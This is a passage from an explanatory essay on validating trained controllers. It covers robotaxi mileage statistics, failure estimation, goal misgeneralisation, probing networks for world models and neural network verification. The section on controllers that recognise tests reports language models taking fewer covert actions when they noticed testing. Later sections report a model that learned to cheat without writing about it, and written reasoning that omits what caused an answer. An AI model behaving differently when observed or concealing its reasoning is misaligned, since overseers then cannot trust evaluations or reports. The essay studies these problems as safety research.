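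Ten years later, Waymo, a robotaxi company whose cars rely heavily on trained networks, has almost reached the first figure, though with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. Two happened during the period covered by the mileage figure. If both count, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. Whether they should count is debatable, because the national rate includes every death regardless of fault but counts a five-car crash only once, while the same crash could appear in the records of all five cars.

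The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to test. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a September 2026 article in the French magazine Clubic, gives Waymo's estimate that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. It also reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, which found 81 per cent fewer over 50 million miles. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

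All of these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging controller. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, quotes Strigini as saying that the mileage argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". He thinks its conclusion is right. But companies update their software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run after the repair can show that it didn't. Engineers can see which lines changed in a written program, but retraining a network to correct one late stop may shift every weight. The clean runs on record come from the old network.

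### A low rate and many kinds of failure

A completeness claim is about kinds of failure, and two controllers with the same failure rate can have very different numbers of kinds. For example, one brake controller might fail once in 10,000 runs, always because of low sun, while another fails equally often but from a hundred different causes, each responsible for one failure in a million runs. In 30,000 test runs, engineers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first controller's only kind of failure. They should expect about three failures of the second controller, and so would miss about 97 of its hundred kinds.

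Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors first, so each further fault takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate less.

Testers can estimate the chance that the next unsafe run will be of a kind they have not yet seen, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of unsafe runs collected. If testers have sorted 200 unsafe runs of the trained brake into kinds, and four kinds contain just one run each, the estimate is 4/200, or 2 per cent.

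Only four of the 200 unsafe runs show a kind of failure that appears in none of the other 199. If the next unsafe run comes from the same source, the chance that its kind of failure is new should be about the same, or 2 per cent. If the brake fails in 1 per cent of all runs, roughly one run in 5,000 will show a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

An estimate based on four runs is rough, and the true figure could easily be double. The estimate also gives only the total probability of the unseen kinds, so the 2 per cent could belong to one kind or to several hundred very rare ones. Any of them might be more dangerous than any kind on the list.

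The estimate also depends on what the analysts count as a kind. Suppose the four single runs were late stops on wet asphalt, on wet leaves, on spilt diesel and on fresh snow. Analysts whose system model has no variable for grip might record all four as "brakes too late" and put them with fifty others. No kind would then have exactly one member, and the estimate would fall to zero. Analysts who treated every difference between two camera images as important would get 200 kinds and an estimate of 100 per cent. The estimate measures how thoroughly the tests have covered the analysts' own categories, so it isn't an independent check on whether those categories are right.

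Service experience shows that a fleet with a low injury rate can still fail in new ways. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car news site AutoSpies, Waymo filed two recalls on one day covering 4,488 vehicles. One followed a crash in May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, and it drove on into another vehicle. In STPA's terms, a plausible explanation is that the process model no longer included the officer or the instruction, although the account doesn't establish this. Testers would have had no reason to stage this situation if they had never thought of "officer temporarily out of sight" as a variable.

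### Tests that differ from use

The failure bound applies to the mixture of situations in the test. Suppose a network-controlled brake never fails on dry roads but fails on 5 per cent of approaches on wet ones. If 2 per cent of the test runs are wet, its failure rate in the test is 0.1 per cent. In a town where 20 per cent of approaches are wet, the same network and brakes would fail on 1 per cent of approaches, ten times the rate in the test.

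If engineers know how the mixture changes, they can correct for it. When no situation is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *c* times the rate in the test. With *c* = 10, a test bound of one in 10,000 becomes one in 1,000 in use. But if drivers meet a situation that the test never included, no finite *c* exists and the bound no longer holds. Littlewood and Strigini similarly wrote in 1993 that an ordinary program's reliability holds only for a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

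The insurance institute's study suggests that location can matter a lot. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers, but in Austin it was 4 per cent above. Clubic does not report how many of the miles were in Austin, so chance may explain part of the gap. Companies also restrict where and when their cars drive. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. because, according to Elon Musk, the company is still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. The cars' record therefore includes no driving at 3 a.m.

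Test runs also have to be independent. An engineer learns much less from thirty thousand simulated approaches to the same van on the same street, differing only in speed, than from thirty thousand independent runs.

### Policies that agree in training and part later

When the test situations resemble the training situations, a clean result may not show which of several rules the network has learned. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. Ten thousand further levels of this kind without a failure would have bounded the failure rate on such levels at 0.03 per cent, but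 no number of them could have shown which rule the network had learned.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained player still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. In another of their games, the player opened chests with keys, and there were more chests than keys in training. When they made keys plentiful, the player collected far more than it could use.

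The same is true of the trained brake controller that responds to darkness instead of wet asphalt. It will pass a test set drawn from its training recordings but brake late in daytime rain.

Engineers can break the link if they know about it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the player ignored it much less often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues search for such levels automatically, giving extra weight in training to levels where the network does much worse than it could. They prove that a network which fully minimised its worst shortfall would not misgeneralise in this way. In their experiments on small grid worlds, this training was more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but it did not always find the ideal policy. The search also covers only what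 the level generator can vary, so a generator that never separates rain from darkness can't produce the level that would expose the problem with the brake.

### Controllers that recognise a test

A controller can also respond to signs that it is being tested. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and reduce pollution only then, a practice American regulators exposed in 2015. A network could learn a similar dependence without anyone intending it. If the trained brake was trained on a track with orange cones, for example, it might brake early whenever cones are in view.

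Language models have far more clues that they are being tested, because test scenarios often read like tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether models act differently when they recognise that they are being tested. They measured covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to the task. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of test cases, and in 0.4 per cent after training intended to prevent them. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the experiments indicated that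 they took fewer covert actions when they recognised this than when they did not. Some of the reduction may therefore be specific to tests.

In the same month Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested. By February 2026 the problem had begun to prevent some assessments. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo gave no formal verdict on the model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

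Such recognition can greatly weaken the zero-failure bound. Suppose a model completes 30,000 runs without an unsafe action, but recognises 99 per cent of them as tests and may act differently when it doesn't. Only the other 300 runs are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound on its rate of unsafe actions rises from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. To make this correction, testers need to know which runs the model recognised. They can identify some from its written remarks, but a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them, and testers can then look for evidence of recognition only inside the network.

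## Experiments on whether a network contains a readable process model

Engineers can record every *activation* in a trained braking network, meaning every intermediate number it calculates between the camera image and the brake command. Analysts using STPA would like to find the controller's process model among these numbers, but there may not be one. A network that responds to a rapidly growing shape in the image could stop the car in time without representing distance, speed or grip.

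### Must a good controller contain a model?

A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seems to settle whether a good controller must contain a model of the process it controls. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome as steady as possible, as measured by its entropy, −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*) over the possible outcomes *z*. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

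Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than its title. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it shows that the simplest of the optimal regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a coarse copy in which several states of the system share one state of the regulator. If two actions in the same state lead to the same outcome, a regulator that alternates between them is needlessly complicated. The simplest regulator always takes the same action in a given state, and Conant and Ashby count this assignment of actions to states as a model.

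Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof therefore leaves out good regulators that are more complicated than necessary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the "model" could assign the same action to every state. The hand-written brake assigns "brake" or "don't brake" to each combination of *d* and *v*, and this division into two classes is already a model by the theorem's standard. An analyst could not use such a model to find out whether a trained brake represents grip. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's full state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, consider such premises very unlikely to hold in practice.

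Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers controllers with limited sensors. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its surroundings stay within acceptable limits indefinitely from some set of starting states. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with the sensor data. But the beliefs may be trivial, and two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same agent. Analysts who fill in the brake's process model on this basis are therefore choosing an interpretation that may not be the only one to fit its behaviour.

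### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Later theorems reach stronger conclusions by assuming more about the agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent still decides well after many different changes to its surroundings, its decisions under those changes determine the causal relations among the variables that affect the result. This holds for almost all decision problems of the kind they study. The causal relations can be reconstructed exactly if the agent's decisions are the best possible, and if they fall slightly short, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall, called *regret*.

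This result could help the analysts if it applied to the brake, because a brake that works well however rain and light vary can't treat darkness as a substitute for water. But the proof covers only decisions that don't influence the surroundings, such as labelling an image, and braking changes the gap. The analysts would also first have to show that the brake works well under all those changes, which is much of what they hoped to learn from its process model.

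Richens and colleagues allow the agent to influence its surroundings. They assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with a route from every state to every other. Action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent accepts goals made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, where *n* is the *depth*. It has a *failure rate* δ if its chance of achieving each such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

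Suppose a delivery robot of this kind slips on a certain ramp with probability 0.3. Someone who sees only the robot's choices can recover this number.

1. Offer the robot a choice of two goals. Both require it to drive onto the ramp nine times, returning to the bottom after each attempt. The first goal is to slip at most *r* times, and the second is to slip more than *r* times.
2. Observe which goal it pursues. Once on the ramp the robot can't control whether it slips, so a competent robot pursues the goal that is more likely to succeed.
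3. Raise *r* from 0 to 9. At *r* = 0 the robot pursues the second goal, since it will probably slip at least once. It switches to the first goal when *r* reaches the median number of slips, which is 3.
4. The median is roughly *P*(*n* + 1) rounded down, here with *n* = 9 attempts, so a switch at 3 puts *P* between about 0.3 and 0.4. With 99 attempts the switch comes at 30, and *P* lies between about 0.30 and 0.31.
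5. Repeat this for every state, action and next state. The result is a full table of how the environment responds to the robot's actions.

A robot that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate *P̂* obeys

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.3 the bound has these values:

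| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that can pursue very deep goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it usually fails. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a brake line bursts on one in 1,000 brake applications, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of a burst. An agent can be this competent without representing burst brake lines, and hazard analysts spend much of their time on such rare events.

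Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action. An emergency brake takes no instructions and has one fixed task, so the main theorem gives no reason to expect a process model in it. A coding agent that carries out long and varied instructions is a better fit, though it can't see everything that affects its work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, from which one recovers a poorer model. Real agents are also much better at some tasks than at others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies single transitions, using goals that depend on the transition.

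In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

An analyst who obtained such a table for a coding agent would know what information the agent's choices contain. As Richens and colleagues say, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses this information to plan. The procedure is also meant to recover a model of the true environment, whereas STPA analysts look for places where the process model is wrong. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. This variant is closer to what the analysts need, but it assumes from the start that a model exists.

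### The board inside an Othello network

Other researchers have looked for models in the activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 million games of Othello. In this game, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The researchers gave the network only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

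They then trained *probes*, small separate classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether each square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A more flexible probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network's activations.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the board position, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards moves that are legal on the edited board, which is evidence that the network uses the board position to predict moves.

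Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a linear representation by probing for whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is instead of whether it is black. Analysts who probe a brake controller's network for grip could fail in the same way if the network represents stopping distance instead. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the investigation with seven language models and matched the board to their internal features with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

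### A taxi network with a good map and bad routes

Othello networks encouraged the view that networks which predict well have learned how their world works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this view with taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and learned to predict the next turn. One network trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, the networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

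Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a process model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. They therefore devised two stricter measures. *Compression* tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. *Distinction* tests whether it allows different continuations after routes to different intersections. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal turns, as if the taxi had met a detour.

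| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of true differences reproduced | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

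Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they corrupted routes from the true map at the same error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the map of the city.

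Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. They calculated a characteristic activation pattern for each intersection and could use these patterns to identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections at least 90 per cent of the time. In a "teleportation" test, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's actual position and added the pattern for another intersection. The network's next turn then suited the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used patterns from random intersections. They also found a representation of the destination's direction, which they call a goal compass. Without it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

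Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the way the network stores the map. Thousands of intersection patterns overlap in a small part of the activations. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the pattern of another intersection can override it. The network then makes a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. When the researchers artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. They also re-examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The activations encoded the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

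In STPA's terms, the process model has the right structure but sometimes the wrong current state. Engineers should therefore improve the network's position tracking instead of retraining it on the street map. Vafa and colleagues couldn't have told a wrong state from a wrong structure by looking at the routes alone.

The network trained on shortest routes has no such map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in it, even though the earlier probe had found the right intersection in 91 per cent of examples. The two teams used different probes. An average over examples can also be high if the probe works mainly at the busiest intersections, and the others may matter more to a safety engineer.

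Training can make a network easier to read. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a probe identified the intersection reached by a turn with 95 per cent accuracy in a network trained this way, against 82 per cent in a network of the same size trained without the extra task.

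### Predicting orbits without the force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can predict a process almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of new orbits had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force, then used software to search for the formula that best fit its outputs. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none correct. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a learner that had direct access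 to the masses, positions and velocities.

The general method, called an *inductive bias probe*, briefly trains the network on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. It then checks whether the network gives the same answers for situations that share a state and different answers for those that don't. Othello networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which training did not penalize. A trained brake controller could similarly treat a wet road and a heavy trailer as the same state, because both call for earlier braking. This would do no harm until the controller also had to steer, since the two require different steering.

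The method measures how a network learns new tasks, so it gives only indirect evidence about a brake controller whose weights stay fixed. A network that fails a test for Newton's law may also still have a good model of a different kind. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers which see 100 past positions of a planet calculate the dimensions of its elliptical orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, while those limited to two positions calculate forces, as Isaac Newton did. Kepler's ellipses predict the orbit of an undisturbed planet very well, but they go wrong if a passing star pulls on the planet.

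### Written reasoning and concepts a model could put into words

The reasoning a language model writes before acting may be an incomplete description of its process model. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In most of these cases, an analyst relying on the written reasoning would not have learned that the hint caused the answer.

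Anthropic also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, but when asked for its method, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Later models have replaced all three of these models, and their rates may differ. Written reasoning is probably more informative on problems that a model can't solve without it. Training can also make it unreliable as evidence. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

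Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures an activation's average causal effect on later output across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). They call the resulting set of representations the J-space and argue that it works like a *global workspace*, a proposed brain mechanism that makes a small part of the brain's information available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) give an outside commentary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, though they discussed the work with one of its authors while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

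Such a lens could reveal that a coding agent represents a task as a test even though its written reasoning never mentions this. If the lens showed nothing concerning, that would be weaker evidence, because an activation that changes the output in only one context out of a thousand has a small average effect and could easily be missed. If most processing is automatic, some causes of an unsafe action may also lie outside the J-space.

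### From a readable variable to a process model

Suppose a probe detects wet roads from the trained brake's activations with 95 per cent accuracy. The analysts want to record "road surface" as a variable in the controller's process model and conclude that this variable makes the controller brake earlier in the rain.

A probe for wetness may be detecting something else, such as darkness. If the two coincide in 95 per cent of the recordings, a probe that responds only to darkness will be right about wetness 95 per cent of the time. Engineers would again have to vary the two independently, and they should also probe an untrained network for comparison. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude of an intersection from the trained taxi network with an *R*² of 0.99, but they also got 0.53 from the untrained network.

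Even if the brake represents wetness, it may not use that representation. Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the taxi network uses the coordinates they found. To settle this for the brake, engineers would edit its representation of wetness and measure whether the brake acts earlier.

A successful edit doesn't rule out other influences. In 24 per cent of the taxi network's illegal turns, the strongest pattern was for the correct intersection, but weaker patterns for other intersections caused the mistake. An analyst who read off the taxi's apparent position would have found nothing wrong. In the braking controller, wetness could move the braking point by three metres and a shadow across the road by five.

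The variable may also lose its meaning in unfamiliar conditions. In 29 per cent of the illegal turns, the position signal had broken down so much that the leading pattern had almost nothing in common with the correct one. A probe produces an output for any activations, so one fitted only to wet and dry asphalt would classify black ice as one or the other.

Even so, the taxi study shows what interpretability can contribute to validation. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 93.5 per cent of the illegal turns into four types of cause and tested each type by editing the activations. Their result resembles a list of loss scenarios for a trained controller, with experimental support for each entry, whereas the published STPA case studies offered only plausible guesses at this step. The analysis also suggested a repair by adding more long rides far from the destination to the training data.

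The researchers could do this because they knew the whole map of the network's world, which has a finite number of intersections and one definite result for every turn. Nobody has such a complete description of a public road. Analysts who never thought of grip will not train a probe to look for it. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into recurring patterns that analysts don't have to specify in advance, but people must still work out what each pattern means. Richens and colleagues add that when researchers train a probe on known answers, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both. The engineers may also have to repeat the work after every retraining.

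Developers have so far used interpretability for narrower claims. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for more capable models, including a hypothetical argument that relied on interpretability. The company's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an actual use. To test one specific objection, that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognising artificial scenarios. In some tests the model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which showed that the objection was partly right.

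Analysts could use edits in the same way on the trained brake. An entry in the system model might read "Raising the network's representation of wetness makes it brake earlier (tested between 10 and 20 metres per second, by day and by night)". Engineers could repeat that test after each retraining. However, even many successful edits could not establish that the network's braking depends only on distance, speed and grip.

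## Proofs about trained controllers and the safeguards around them

Tests and edits give engineers evidence about the cases they tried. A proof can cover every case in a stated set, even an infinite one, so it comes closer to the "every" in a completeness claim. Engineers can prove something about the trained network itself, or they can treat the network as unknown and prove that a simpler device around it keeps the system safe.

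### Proving a rule for every input in a set

To verify a network, engineers choose a set of inputs and a rule for the outputs. A program then tries to prove that the network's output follows the rule for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

This is feasible because many networks consist of simple units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum *x* of its inputs and passes on max(0, *x*), a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that for any fixed pattern of on (positive) and off units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Linear programming can then check the rule for that pattern. But 300 units have up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, too many to check one by one.

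Verification tools therefore start with rough ranges and look at separate patterns only where the ranges are too rough. Suppose the trained brake's last layer turns an urgency *x*, somewhere between 0 and 2, into the braking level

*b* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1),

and the engineers want to prove that *b* is never negative.

1. Take the two terms separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *b* lies between −1 and 2. This range is an over-approximation, because the terms can't reach those extremes together, and it leaves the question open.
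2. Split the range at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on.
3. Below 1 the second unit is off, so *b* = *x*, which is at least 0. Above 1 both units are on, so *b* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The rule holds for every *x* from 0 to 2.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that extended linear programming to ReLU networks and split units only when it had to. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's relative position, direction and speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One rule they checked was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to Ladner,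 Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

At the 2026 competition, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the rule held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Tools can also handle much larger networks if the set of inputs is small. One tool answered all 18 questions about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each question concerned changes to between one and all of the pixels in a given picture. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, are harder to analyze. The two in the competition had only about 70,000 parameters each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of 200 statements about them. Each statement allowed every pixel value to change by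 at most 1/255 of its full range.

For the trained brake, a result like this would mean that if it brakes for one photograph of a parked van, it also brakes for every image that differs from the photograph by at most one barely visible step per pixel. An image of the same van in the rain, or a metre further away, differs by much more. Engineers can say "every wet road" in words, but they have no list of pixel ranges that contains all pictures of wet roads and nothing else. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are already physical quantities.

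Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network of this kind that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. It classified 84 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and a tool could certify 66 per cent against pixel changes of 2/255. For a version trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

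The verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 statements about vision transformers, but whoever prepared those statements had removed most of the ones with counterexamples, so a tool that reported proofs too readily would also have scored well. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network runs on rounded numbers, so a verdict close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that another program can check. This would also address doubts about the runner-up, Vibecheck, which made no recorded errors but which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning largely written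 by an AI.

### From one decision to a moving aircraft

To prove that the car stops or that the aircraft stays on the runway, engineers need a *closed-loop* proof. A proof about a single output isn't enough, because each output changes the state of the system, which changes the next input. A closed-loop proof requires a model of the controlled process, called the plant. The 2026 competition included nine such control tasks, with two to six state variables. In another of its benchmarks, the plant model is itself a network, trained to approximate the motion of a small drone. A proof there holds for the approximation, and someone still has to measure how far the real drone departs from it.

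A camera adds a further gap in the system model. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) say a central challenge is the lack of a mathematical model linking an aircraft's state to the images its network processes. Researchers have studied this gap mostly with TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from images taken by a camera on its right wing. A hand-written rule turns the estimate into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

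The rest of the loop is simple. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the aircraft taxis at *v* = 5 metres per second, and its distance *p* from the centreline and heading error *θ* change at each time step Δ*t* as follows:

*p* ← *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin *θ*

*θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*

Here *L* is the distance between the front and rear wheels, and the steering angle is *φ* = −0.74*p̂* − 0.44*θ̂*, where the hats mark the network's estimates. Suppose the network's estimate of the position is always 2 metres too low, so *p̂* = *p* − 2. The aircraft then settles on a line 2 metres from the centreline, where *p̂* is zero and the steering is neutral. This breaks Boeing's requirement, although the equations of motion and the steering rule are both correct. The proof therefore depends on a model of the network's estimates at each position.

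The 2021 work gets this model from a second trained network, which generates a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and the controller together form one network with four inputs, which is small enough to verify. The competition has a similar benchmark for cars, where a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and another network estimates that distance. The best tools settled 20 of its 21 questions and found counterexamples in 12. But these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a wet runway if it never draws one.

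Santa Cruz and Shoukry instead use the camera's geometry, which works for an object as regular as a runway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the whole loop as a chain of discrete states, with probabilities for the transitions and for the network's outputs. This can bound the risk, but the probabilities have to be estimated from a sample of images, so the bound has the same limits as a failure rate from tests.

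*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) shows that a failure can depend on one detail of the image. The researchers calculated which starting positions would lead to the aircraft leaving the runway, and compared the result with that for an aircraft with perfect position estimates. The network did especially badly near the runway's edges. In one case it mistook a runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image, the aircraft stayed on. The 2020 team had included a tyre mark among the things it varied, then dropped it because its effect was negligible. That was reasonable for that mark, but a generator built from a similar list of variables might never have produced the marking that caused this failure.

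Analysts can also leave out the model of perception. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lets TaxiNet's estimates take any value at any time, like the free controller that made the table of unsafe control actions independent of the network. An aircraft given arbitrary estimates can leave the runway, so the method works out which assumptions about the estimates would keep it on. Engineers can then test whether the network satisfies those assumptions, or have a device check them while the aircraft is moving.

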